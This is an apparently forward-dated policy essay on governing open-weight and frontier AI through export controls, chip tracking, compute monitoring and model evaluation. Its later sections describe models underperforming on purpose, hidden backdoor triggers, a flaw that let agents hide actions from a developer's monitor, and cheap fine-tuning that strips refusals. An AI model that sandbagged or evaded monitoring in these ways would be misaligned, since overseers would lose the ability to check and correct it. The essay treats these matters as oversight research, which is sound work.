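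Commerce could narrow the exclusion. It did so in 2020 for files that are ready to load into a gun-making machine, and those files remain subject to control even if someone posts them online. A similar exception for weights would let officials require a licence before publication, and a developer would challenge it as a restriction on speech. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption source code. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a larger panel could decide.

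People write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody reads a file of 2.8 trillion model weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. These protections would help regulation hold, because a developer could get a prompt ruling from a judge before publishing.

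### Where control still works

Governments have the most power over an open model before its release. British and American officials published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They knew roughly what the model could do, but neither government could order a company in Beijing to delay the release.

The Chinese government could have restricted the open release of Kimi K3, and it is now considering rules that might let it restrict such releases. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of some models with at least 2 trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Like the American regulations, the draft exempts technology already in the public domain. It also promises simpler procedures for open-source exports,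 such as automatic licences. These would hardly slow down a developer like Moonshot, but officials could later stop issuing them automatically. The proposal was open for comment until 15 November. Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the final rules will determine which transfers need approval.

After release, a government can still act against the sites where people find the file. It could order Hugging Face to remove a model, which would stop casual users, but someone with a copy could share it from another country or directly with other users. Tech Policy Press argues for banning open models that fail a mandatory safety review. It compares the objection that only law-abiding people would obey such a ban to a familiar argument against gun control. The comparison partly holds because a law can reduce harm without stopping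 every offender, but copying a file costs almost nothing, unlike making a gun. A ban would therefore reduce ordinary use more than it would stop determined attackers.

Cloud companies are easier to regulate than people running private copies, and they handle a lot of the use of open models. Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text processed in mid-2026 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, according to National Law Review. A government can find and fine the companies that run models for these customers. It could require them to run a filter on an open model, much as Anthropic does on Fable, or to check who is renting their chips.

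Governments can also influence the businesses and agencies that use a model. Lawfare reports that Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, and a hospital or bank regulator could set similar conditions. A company with premises and insurance will usually obey. But the rules need to be clear about what they cover. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how an American ban on Chinese models would apply to a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or to a version hosted in Europe.

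Restricting chips works better against large-scale use than against a single attack. A government that restricts chips can make it hard to serve a model as large as Kimi K3 to millions of people, but a criminal who can rent the model needs no chips of his own. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at its simulated network attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models.

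Chip controls may have more effect on what developers can publish next. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that on 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips used in data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing power to companies based in China. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip exports by renting computing power in third countries. If Chinese developers cannot rent enough chips abroad, they may take longer to train a successor to Kimi K3, but the rule does not affect the copies people already have.

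The rule may also be vulnerable in court because it departs from BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. The June order had the same weakness, but this time the government published its rule and asked for comments. Chip controls can also be evaded. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot, the company that made Kimi K3, of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips. If he was right, the existing controls failed to prevent it.

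### Who has to be reviewed before release

The US government does not ask developers to submit open-weight models for its safety review. At a closed meeting on 4 August, White House officials told AI companies that Chinese open-weight models would be outside the voluntary testing programme that followed President Trump's June executive order, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Hess (2026) writes in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American open-weight models are reportedly exempt too, and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

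According to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by 오 in *WSJ "美 개방형 AI모델, 당국의 사전 검증 대상에서 제외"*, developers of the most advanced closed models would submit them about a month before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to. Open-model developers such as Nvidia could lose the exemption as their models become more powerful.

The programme is voluntary, so the exemption removes no legal duty, but it does shift official attention away from models that nobody can correct or withdraw and towards those that a developer still can. There is a reasonable case for leaving out Chinese developers, which Washington cannot compel, and weaker models, which may not be worth a month of testers' time. Neither reason applies to an American company about to publish a model near the frontier. A capability threshold would cover that company and still exempt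 small developers.

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training material. The exemption doesn't apply to a model with systemic risk, so its developer has the same duties as the developer of a closed model and can face the same fines. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the abandoned American category.

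According to the Act's preamble, developers may find it harder to comply after an open release. People who alter a copy may also escape the Act's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

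### A limit on companies and governments

Many people want open models because nobody can switch them off. A company that runs its own copy does not have to send its data to a developer or worry that the developer will change or retire the model. Open models also weaken a closed developer's threat to withdraw. The Atlantic Council cites a letter of July 2026 in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other companies argued that open-weight models strengthen competition and spread the gains from AI. Nvidia sells chips to people who run such models and Microsoft rents out computing power, so both have a commercial interest. The start-ups behind a similar letter, however, would benefit as customers, and they cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products.

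Open models also protect users from governments cutting off access. Lawfare reports that after the June order took Fable offline, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any company could download it and use it across borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government also published a model, and a Japanese laboratory promised advanced AI without the risk of export controls. The article attributes all three announcements to the order. The order may explain their timing and advertising, but training a leading model takes longer than a few days. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues more cautiously that the shutdown helped Chinese open-weight developers and undermined Washington's aim of getting the world to adopt American AI.

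When Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models, the hosted models it tried blocked the work because their filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The company instead ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, according to the Atlantic Council. It did not need approval from any developer or government to do so.

An official at OpenAI has argued that open models discourage investment in frontier development and could lead to what he called "full AI communism", with the state supplying AI as a public service. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that both claims rest on a misunderstanding of how markets create value, and recommends keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. If open models did slow investment, some people worried about the pace of AI would welcome the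 slowdown.

The objection about irreversible misuse is more serious. A published model works equally well for a hospital that the US government has unfairly cut off and for a criminal whom a court has lawfully barred from using AI. AISI lists the benefits of open weights and uses them in its own research, but it still considers the release of a highly capable hacking model a persistent risk that nobody can undo. How much harm a release adds depends on what attackers could already do. For Kimi K3 in July, the added harm was probably some automation of attacks on poorly protected networks. An open model as capable as Mythos 5 could do much more harm, and its developer would have to judge the risk before publishing because it could not correct a mistake afterwards.

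Open models also protect their users from outside control only as long as someone keeps publishing good ones. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend them to smaller countries as a hedge against losing access to American AI, but find the hedge more exposed to politics than people commonly assume. Most of the leading open models come from a few companies in China, whose government may soon require licenses to export them. A hospital that downloaded Kimi K3 can keep it whatever Beijing decides. But if open models go on improving as they have since 2025, that copy will be out of date within a year or so, and the hospital will need another developer willing and allowed to publish a better one.

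## What verifying compute would change

Developers will need thousands of advanced chips to train the next leading models, whether open or closed. A regulator that could monitor those chips without relying on the companies' word might learn of a model months before its release. It would need to know where the chips are, who is using them, and whether they are being used to train a large model or for something else, such as answering customers' questions.

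### A plan from 2023

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how countries could check one another's compliance with limits on large training runs, and much of the later work builds on it. Each AI chip would occasionally log a short code computed from the weights in its memory. Developers would keep a record of every large run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors would collect the logs from a random sample of chips and re-run short stretches of the declared training to see whether the codes matched. They would also track chips from the factory to the data centre, so that nobody could assemble a large cluster without their knowledge.

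The sample could be small. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, so a secret run on 100,000 of them would have taken up just under 6%. If each equivalent were one chip, a random sample of 50 chips would include at least one from the secret run about 95% of the time. But the chips' logs would have to be trustworthy, which would require secure firmware that commercial chips did not have when Shavit wrote. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, credits Shavit with a simpler check, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to random chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing about what it is computing.

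Two papers from 2024 applied similar ideas to domestic regulation. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued that compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms because authorities can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because few companies make the chips. They suggested a registry of advanced chips, but warned that careless controls could invade privacy and concentrate power. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed that cloud companies identify their customers, keep records of large jobs and help enforce the rules.

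President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump rescinded, called for companies to tell the government about large data centres, frontier training runs and large computing jobs run by foreign customers on American cloud services. The main American measures since then concern chips abroad that Chinese companies might use. They give the government little information about what American developers train at home.

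### How long a large run takes

Monitoring chips is useful because a large training run takes either a great many of them or a very long time:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

Suppose a run needs 5×10²⁶ operations, 25 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, and each chip delivers 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That rate is only about 40% of an H100's peak at 16-bit precision because chips lose time waiting for data and for one another. The run would take 1.25×10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days, on 100,000 chips and about 7.9 years on 5,000, by which time the model would be out of date.

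| Size of run | 100,000 chips | 5,000 chips | 750 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10²⁶ operations | 145 days | 7.9 years | 53 years |
| 10²⁶ (reporting threshold in Biden's order) | 29 days | 1.6 years | 10.6 years |
| 10²⁵ (EU presumption of systemic risk) | 2.9 days | 58 days | 1.1 years |

Training the largest of these models within a year therefore takes about 40,000 chips, which would be hard to hide from a government that tracked chip sales. The EU's threshold is much easier to cross unnoticed, because a company with 100,000 chips could do so in a few days.

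### Where the chips are

A chip registry would list each advanced chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would update it after a sale or move. This is technically no harder than registering cars, but American officials have no such list. Their export records show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it still has, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). One programme required approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The Commerce Department abolished it in November 2026 (law firm Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

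A registry also depends on honest reports. Chips often pass from the manufacturer through a server builder, a distributor and one of many small resellers, any of whom could forge a document. Avellar and Grunewald therefore rate the effectiveness of checks on export paperwork as low. A new registry would also miss the chips that smugglers have already taken to China. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that these chips amount to 660,000 H100-equivalents, enough for six clusters of 100,000 if one organisation could gather them all.

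Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with the records. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but expensive. A company might still fool the inspectors. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors might have discovered the dummy servers by switching on a few machines. They could also ask an owner to send back randomly chosen chips at short notice, which would be hard to do if the chips were in another country.

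BIS, the export-control agency, lacks the staff and up-to-date technology to inspect every site. The administration requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that would still leave a gap. They suggest using accredited private auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet.

Measuring signal delay is a cheaper way to check a chip's location. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies over fibre within one millisecond is at most about 100 kilometres away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining the delays from several servers to estimate the chip's position, but does not treat network measurements as sufficient on their own. Someone trying to cheat can make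 a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A fast reply to a server in Singapore is therefore good evidence that the chip is not in Shanghai.

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, which makes the estimate less precise. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait. The method also cannot track an unplugged chip.

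The regulator must also know that the reply came from the right chip. Chips currently identify themselves with a secret key stored inside them. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design the key's protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. A well-equipped smuggler might extract the key, install it in a decoy and ship the real chip elsewhere.

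Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by tiny differences left by manufacturing. In their test, many parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip. On 24 rented Nvidia H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time. They have not tested thousands of chips, different temperatures or a determined cheat. Each run also takes about 2.9 seconds, so if a cheat could make it just 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would be enough to hide that the chip had been moved nearly 3,000 kilometres.

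### From a private tool to a legal duty

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States, often called neoclouds, to install its Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). A program on each server sends operating data to an online service that Nvidia runs (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). The tool also checks cryptographically that Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips are genuine, but it does not do this for the generation that includes the H100. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the system also uses signal delay.

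The software covers more than 100,000 chips, less than half the number in SpaceX's Colossus 1 alone. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has not disclosed any penalty for customers that refuse to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia has not given a start date either.

Nvidia announced the requirement shortly before Congress questioned its chief executive about chip smuggling. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it.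 Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But the company's announcement makes it harder for the industry to argue that tracking is infeasible.

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require some way to detect whether exported AI chips have gone to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed that bill, though it has passed one every year for the last half century.

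The Chip Security Act would require less than its name suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes committee text that would let Commerce choose periodic inspections or inventories instead of electronic tracking. Commerce would have a year to impose the first requirement, and better mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. Rehman, who has no legal training, rightly objects that owners could prepare for inspections they expected. Under the text, Commerce could record every exported chip's location and user but would not have to. It could also waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness, ZDNet Korea reports. Eastland's sources say the bill changed little in the final negotiations.

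### Who is using them

A chip's location does not show whose model it is training, because a company in Shenzhen can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet. The cloud company knows more about who is using the chip, because it has a contract with the customer, receives the payments and decides which machines the customer may use. Banks have long had to identify their customers, and regulators can apply the same "know your customer" principle to cloud companies.

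The November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips does this indirectly. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. A company renting only that many would need 53 years to complete the large run in the table above.

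The supplier cannot avoid a licence by not asking who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre refuses to describe them, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten. The rule also covers computing power that a customer uses to train or supply models for a restricted company, as the law firm Jones Day explains in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A Chinese company therefore cannot escape the rule by paying a Singaporean one to do the training. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed can need a new authorisation if the data centre changes how it uses them.

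Customer checks are well established, but a customer can hide behind a shell company. Avellar and Grunewald recommend software that searches corporate filings for concealed links and rate such checks as moderately effective. They note that screening a buyer before an export does not reveal what the buyer does later. Auditors could compare the capacity a cloud company provides with what each customer declared, but this would be a new practice.

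The rule's legal basis is still doubtful. WilmerHale points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. Congress may soon supply that authority, since the AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence package, would also restrict remote access by Chinese companies.

None of this helps much with a company that owns its chips. Google DeepMind uses Google's data centres, so no outside cloud company can report on it. A domestic rule would need to require developers that supply their own compute to keep the same records.

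### What the chips are doing

Electricity meters are the simplest source of evidence about a data centre's activity. At the power per chip of Colossus 1, a cluster of 100,000 chips would draw roughly 140 megawatts, which no utility could overlook. A cluster of 5,000 would draw about 7 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might also use. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Together, those figures could expose a site with far more chips than its operator declares. But they would not show whether the site was training a model, because a data centre busy serving customers uses about as much electricity.

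A cloud company could distinguish training a model from serving it to the public by looking at how the machines behave. Training in one place keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, and the chips exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals. When a model serves the public, demand rises and falls through the day, and separate copies of the model exchange little data. Heim and colleagues thought that cloud companies could often classify work this way using data they already collected, without reading the customer's code.

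Newer training methods have made classification harder. Developers now improve a model's reasoning by having it attempt huge numbers of problems and training it on the successful attempts. While the model works on the problems, the traffic looks much like that of a public service. A customer could also disguise its traffic, though this would slow the training.

Re-running part of the training, as Shavit suggested, would provide much stronger evidence. Repeating one ten-thousandth of the large run would take 1,000 chips about a day and a half. But chips that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different results, so an inspector must allow small mismatches, which a dishonest developer might exploit. The inspector also needs the developer's code and data.

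Avellar and Grunewald list ten checks that could be working within about a year. None of these checks recognises a training run from its behaviour or re-runs any of it. For the next few years, a regulator will therefore probably have to combine customer records and power use with tips from employees. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in 2026, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. That bill covers illegal exports, but a law on undeclared training could offer similar rewards.

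### When a small cluster is enough

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to match an existing model. If efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, matching the result of the 5×10²⁶-operation run would take a ninth as many operations after two years. A cluster of 5,000 chips could then do it in under eleven months instead of 7.9 years. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, a rate they also cite, it would take about a month.

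The leading developers benefit from the same improvements, and have so far used them along with more chips to build better models. The size of a developer's cluster is therefore still a good guide to whether it is at the frontier, but a few years after a dangerous ability first appears, developers with much smaller clusters may have it too. A regulator could lower its threshold each year, but would then have to examine many more harmless runs. Ball (2025) adds in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that thresholds based on training compute missed early reasoning models that were clearly at the frontier. He would regulate the companies that build frontier models, including everything they develop for internal use. For compute, this suggests asking a large developer to account for all its chips, not just to report runs above a certain size.

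Developers can also spread training over several sites so that no single site looks unusual. Twenty clusters of 5,000 chips would finish the large run in 145 days if they lost no time coordinating, or in 290 days if coordination took up half their time. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model of 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents. That took roughly 6×10²² operations, about 8,000 times fewer than the large run, so it does not show that anyone could train a frontier model this way in secret. The November rule accounts for this method by adding together data centres that share work, but a cloud company may not know that its customer is also renting elsewhere.

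Altering a finished model takes so little compute that monitoring is almost useless. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a piece of text), so training Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters on 100 million tokens would take at most about 1.7×10²¹ operations, or some 12 hours on 100 chips. That much training could be enough to remove many of the model's refusals. Running a private copy takes only a few dozen chips, far too few to reach any of the thresholds above.

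Supporters of compute monitoring accept that its value depends on how developers build models. Belfield writes that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or distributed training advanced. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that governments can see AI projects now because training needs many thousands of chips, but they warn that this could change.

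### What a developer could still hide

Compute checks would help most against a gradual relocation, in which a developer puts each new batch of chips abroad. The November rule already provides some of the necessary information. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters if they report every month. If an American developer were gradually moving its computing to Malaysia, those reports could reveal the move while most of its chips were still in the United States. The president would still have to decide whether to stop it. A chip registry also would not show whether researchers or copies of the weights had left the country.

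Verifying compute would help less with models that a developer keeps from the public or from inspectors. Records of 100,000 chips working together for 145 days would give a regulator good reason to ask what they had produced. Such records would raise *p*, the chance of enforcement in the bargaining model above, for any rule that applies to training. But a large developer could hide a smaller run among its ordinary work, and even a complete record would not show whether the resulting model could break into a bank's computers. The European Commission can demand a developer's own records, but because most of the machines are in the United States, it would probably need cooperation from the US government or a cloud company to check them against another source.

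Checks on compute would not make a developer keep selling in Europe. After a model's weights are released openly, they could help a government find the model's large commercial hosts, but not people running private copies.

### Who would hold the records and the switch

A system that can find a secret training run also collects information about everyone else who uses the chips. A competitor could infer that a drug company has a promising project from a record of when it rented 2,000 chips and for how long. Fleet Intelligence sends operating data to Nvidia, a company some of whose customers compete with one another. Regulators could limit the intrusion by collecting only chip counts, hours and customer identities above a high threshold, and deleting the records after a fixed period. The records would still reveal something about large customers, but much less than access to their files would.

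Re-running training carries a greater risk, because the code and data may be worth billions of dollars to another developer. Inspectors could do the work inside a secure building that neither they nor the developer controlled alone, and take out only the result. They would still remember what they saw, so they would also need limits on working for competitors afterwards.

A remote off switch would be more worrying. A chip that reports its location does not necessarily have one, but a manufacturer could build in both functions, for instance by making the chip stop working unless it regularly receives a new digital licence. In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shut-off features in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that its chips had a kill switch. The Chip Security Act would not require one, according to ZDNet Korea, but officials could want one in an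 emergency.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department needed Anthropic to obey its letter to take Fable offline. With a remote shut-off switch in the chips, officials could have stopped the model without anyone's cooperation, but they could also have shut down any hospital system running on the same machines. A hacker who stole the key controlling the switch could also shut the machines down. A law could reduce these risks by forbidding remote shut-off, or by allowing it only with a judge's order and keys held by separate bodies. Reporting a chip's location is useful without a shut-off switch, so Congress can require location reporting while prohibiting the switch.

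Cloud companies would also have conflicts of interest when reporting on their customers. Anthropic's main suppliers are also its rivals, and Amazon and Google have invested in it as well. A supplier might report a rival's ordinary job as suspicious, or overlook a suspicious job at a company it had invested in. Amazon's warning about Fable may have been sincere, but it shows that a supplier's report can have large consequences. A regulator could reduce suppliers' influence by requiring the same figures from every provider and judging them itself. It could also have randomly assigned auditors compare the figures with electricity bills and chip purchases.

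Chip sellers have a similar conflict of interest, since reporting a customer can cost them a sale. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, over suspected smuggling. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, about a year after handing over the case and less than a month after Megaspeed's links to Nvidia's chief executive became a public scandal.

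## What verifying access to models would change

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so even a perfect record of the chips used in training could not distinguish them. It also wouldn't show who is using either version, since a cloud company's customer is Anthropic, not the people who send requests to Claude. A developer can also switch off a filter or replace the version that regulators tested without noticeably changing its use of chips or electricity. To check these things, an evaluator needs access to the model and often to the company's records.

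### From questions to company records

The most basic access lets an evaluator send a model questions and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this is too little. One working attack proves that the model can write one, but failed attempts prove much less. After 300 failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. The rate could still be one in ten thousand, in which case a criminal who automated a million attempts would succeed about 100 times.

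Results also depend on the tools a model can use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A developer could make a model look weaker by giving testers poor software for running it as an agent, or make it look safer by connecting them to a special version. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation in a popular chatbot ranking. It did very well, but it was not the version people could download. Meta had labelled its entry experimental, so it may not have meant to deceive.

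An evaluator can learn more from a version without safeguards, because comparing it with the public version shows how much a filter blocks and what an attacker would gain by getting past it. CAISI says developers frequently give the US government's testers such versions. For a June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final model, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. If that text says the task may be a test, the evaluator knows not to trust the model's good behaviour. But a developer could still hand over a weaker model, or the model could do badly on purpose.

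Access to the weights helps an evaluator detect when a model is failing on purpose, because the evaluator can train the model further. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made models that did badly unless the request contained a password, and found that training on a few good examples was often enough to bring back the hidden ability. If such training doesn't bring out an ability, the evaluator has much better evidence that the model lacks it.

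Access to a model is still not proof that nothing is hidden in it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can hide a trigger that nobody could find by querying it. For some simple kinds of model, even someone with the weights could not find the trigger. Frontier models are very different, but the result is a reason to doubt that inspecting weights could rule out the secret loyalties that Cotra and Forethought fear.

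Training records can show where a behaviour came from, for instance whether the developer rewarded a model for cheating or trained it on the test questions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A developer could hide an embarrassing training run by leaving out its records, though chip records might then reveal the gap.

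Logs of internal use are the most direct evidence of what a model does inside the company and whether the company notices when it misbehaves. A developer could show an evaluator only harmless examples, and the logs may also be incomplete by accident. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August 2026. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the evaluators found a flaw agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. An evaluator relying on that system's records would have missed any actions hidden this way.

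Investigators with access can also have too much material to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' reports were often wrong or left out key details.

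### Tying the tested model to the one on sale

Even a thorough test is of limited use if the developer then sells a different version of the model. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards and that its own testers had confirmed the final version blocked all verified serious hacking jailbreaks. But Britain's AISI could not properly test that final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

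A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file of any size, could solve part of this problem. Changing even one weight produces a different code. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, so a developer could publish it without revealing them. Computing it for a 2.8-terabyte model at two gigabytes a second would take about 23 minutes. The evaluator would record the code of the model it tested, and the developer would later have to show that its servers were running a model with the same code.

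That last step is the difficult one because a developer could keep the tested file on a disk while its servers ran another. One solution is to have the hardware report what it has loaded. Some processors have a protected area that measures the software inside it and signs the result with a key built into the chip. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues used this method in *Attestable Audits* (2025) to build a prototype that ran standard tests on a Llama 3.1 model without requiring the model's owner to reveal the weights or the auditor to reveal the questions. Apple uses a similar system for some of its AI services. It publishes the fingerprints of its server software, and iPhones send data only to servers that can prove they are running a published version.

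However, the developer or its cloud supplier has the chips in its own building. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the signing keys from current Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access, which a dishonest operator would have. Inspectors would therefore need to seal or watch some of the machines as well.

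A mathematical proof could avoid relying on the chip. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang produced proofs that an answer came from a particular model, without revealing the model's weights. Each proof took up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many, so nobody could use this method on every answer. A regulator might one day demand proofs for a few answers chosen at random.

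An easier check is to compare the public model's answers with those of the tested model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) did this for companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 of 31 services gave detectably different answers from the weights Meta had published. This check can reveal a substitution but not the reason for it, which may be innocent, such as compressing the weights to save money.

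The fingerprint would also have to cover the filters and the developer's standing instructions to the model, because changing these can make a safe product dangerous. Developers change them often, sometimes to fix a jailbreak. Requiring a full new test after every change would slow down repairs, so the rule would have to distinguish urgent fixes, which the developer could report afterwards, from changes that loosen a safeguard.

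### What governments can ask to see

The main American arrangement is voluntary. By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic to examine models before release, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were never released to the public. The agreements allow classified testing, and staff from other agencies can take part. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that CAISI has no permanent basis in law.

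A separate review followed President Trump's June order. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) noted that in late July it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model or whether the review was really voluntary. The White House finalised the review framework by early August. It covers models' hacking abilities and remains voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had still not published the framework more than a month later.

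The review is therefore formally voluntary, but after what happened to Fable in June, few developers would feel free to refuse. Without published terms, a company that takes part cannot show that it has done everything the government asked. Britain's AISI also depends on developers' consent. In the EU, however, a developer that sells models there commits an offence if it denies the Commission's evaluators access.

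Meta rejects review before release, but its own proposal goes further in one respect. Companies would give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training, Pielemeier and colleagues report. Officials would learn about a dangerous ability earlier, although the model might change a lot before it was finished.

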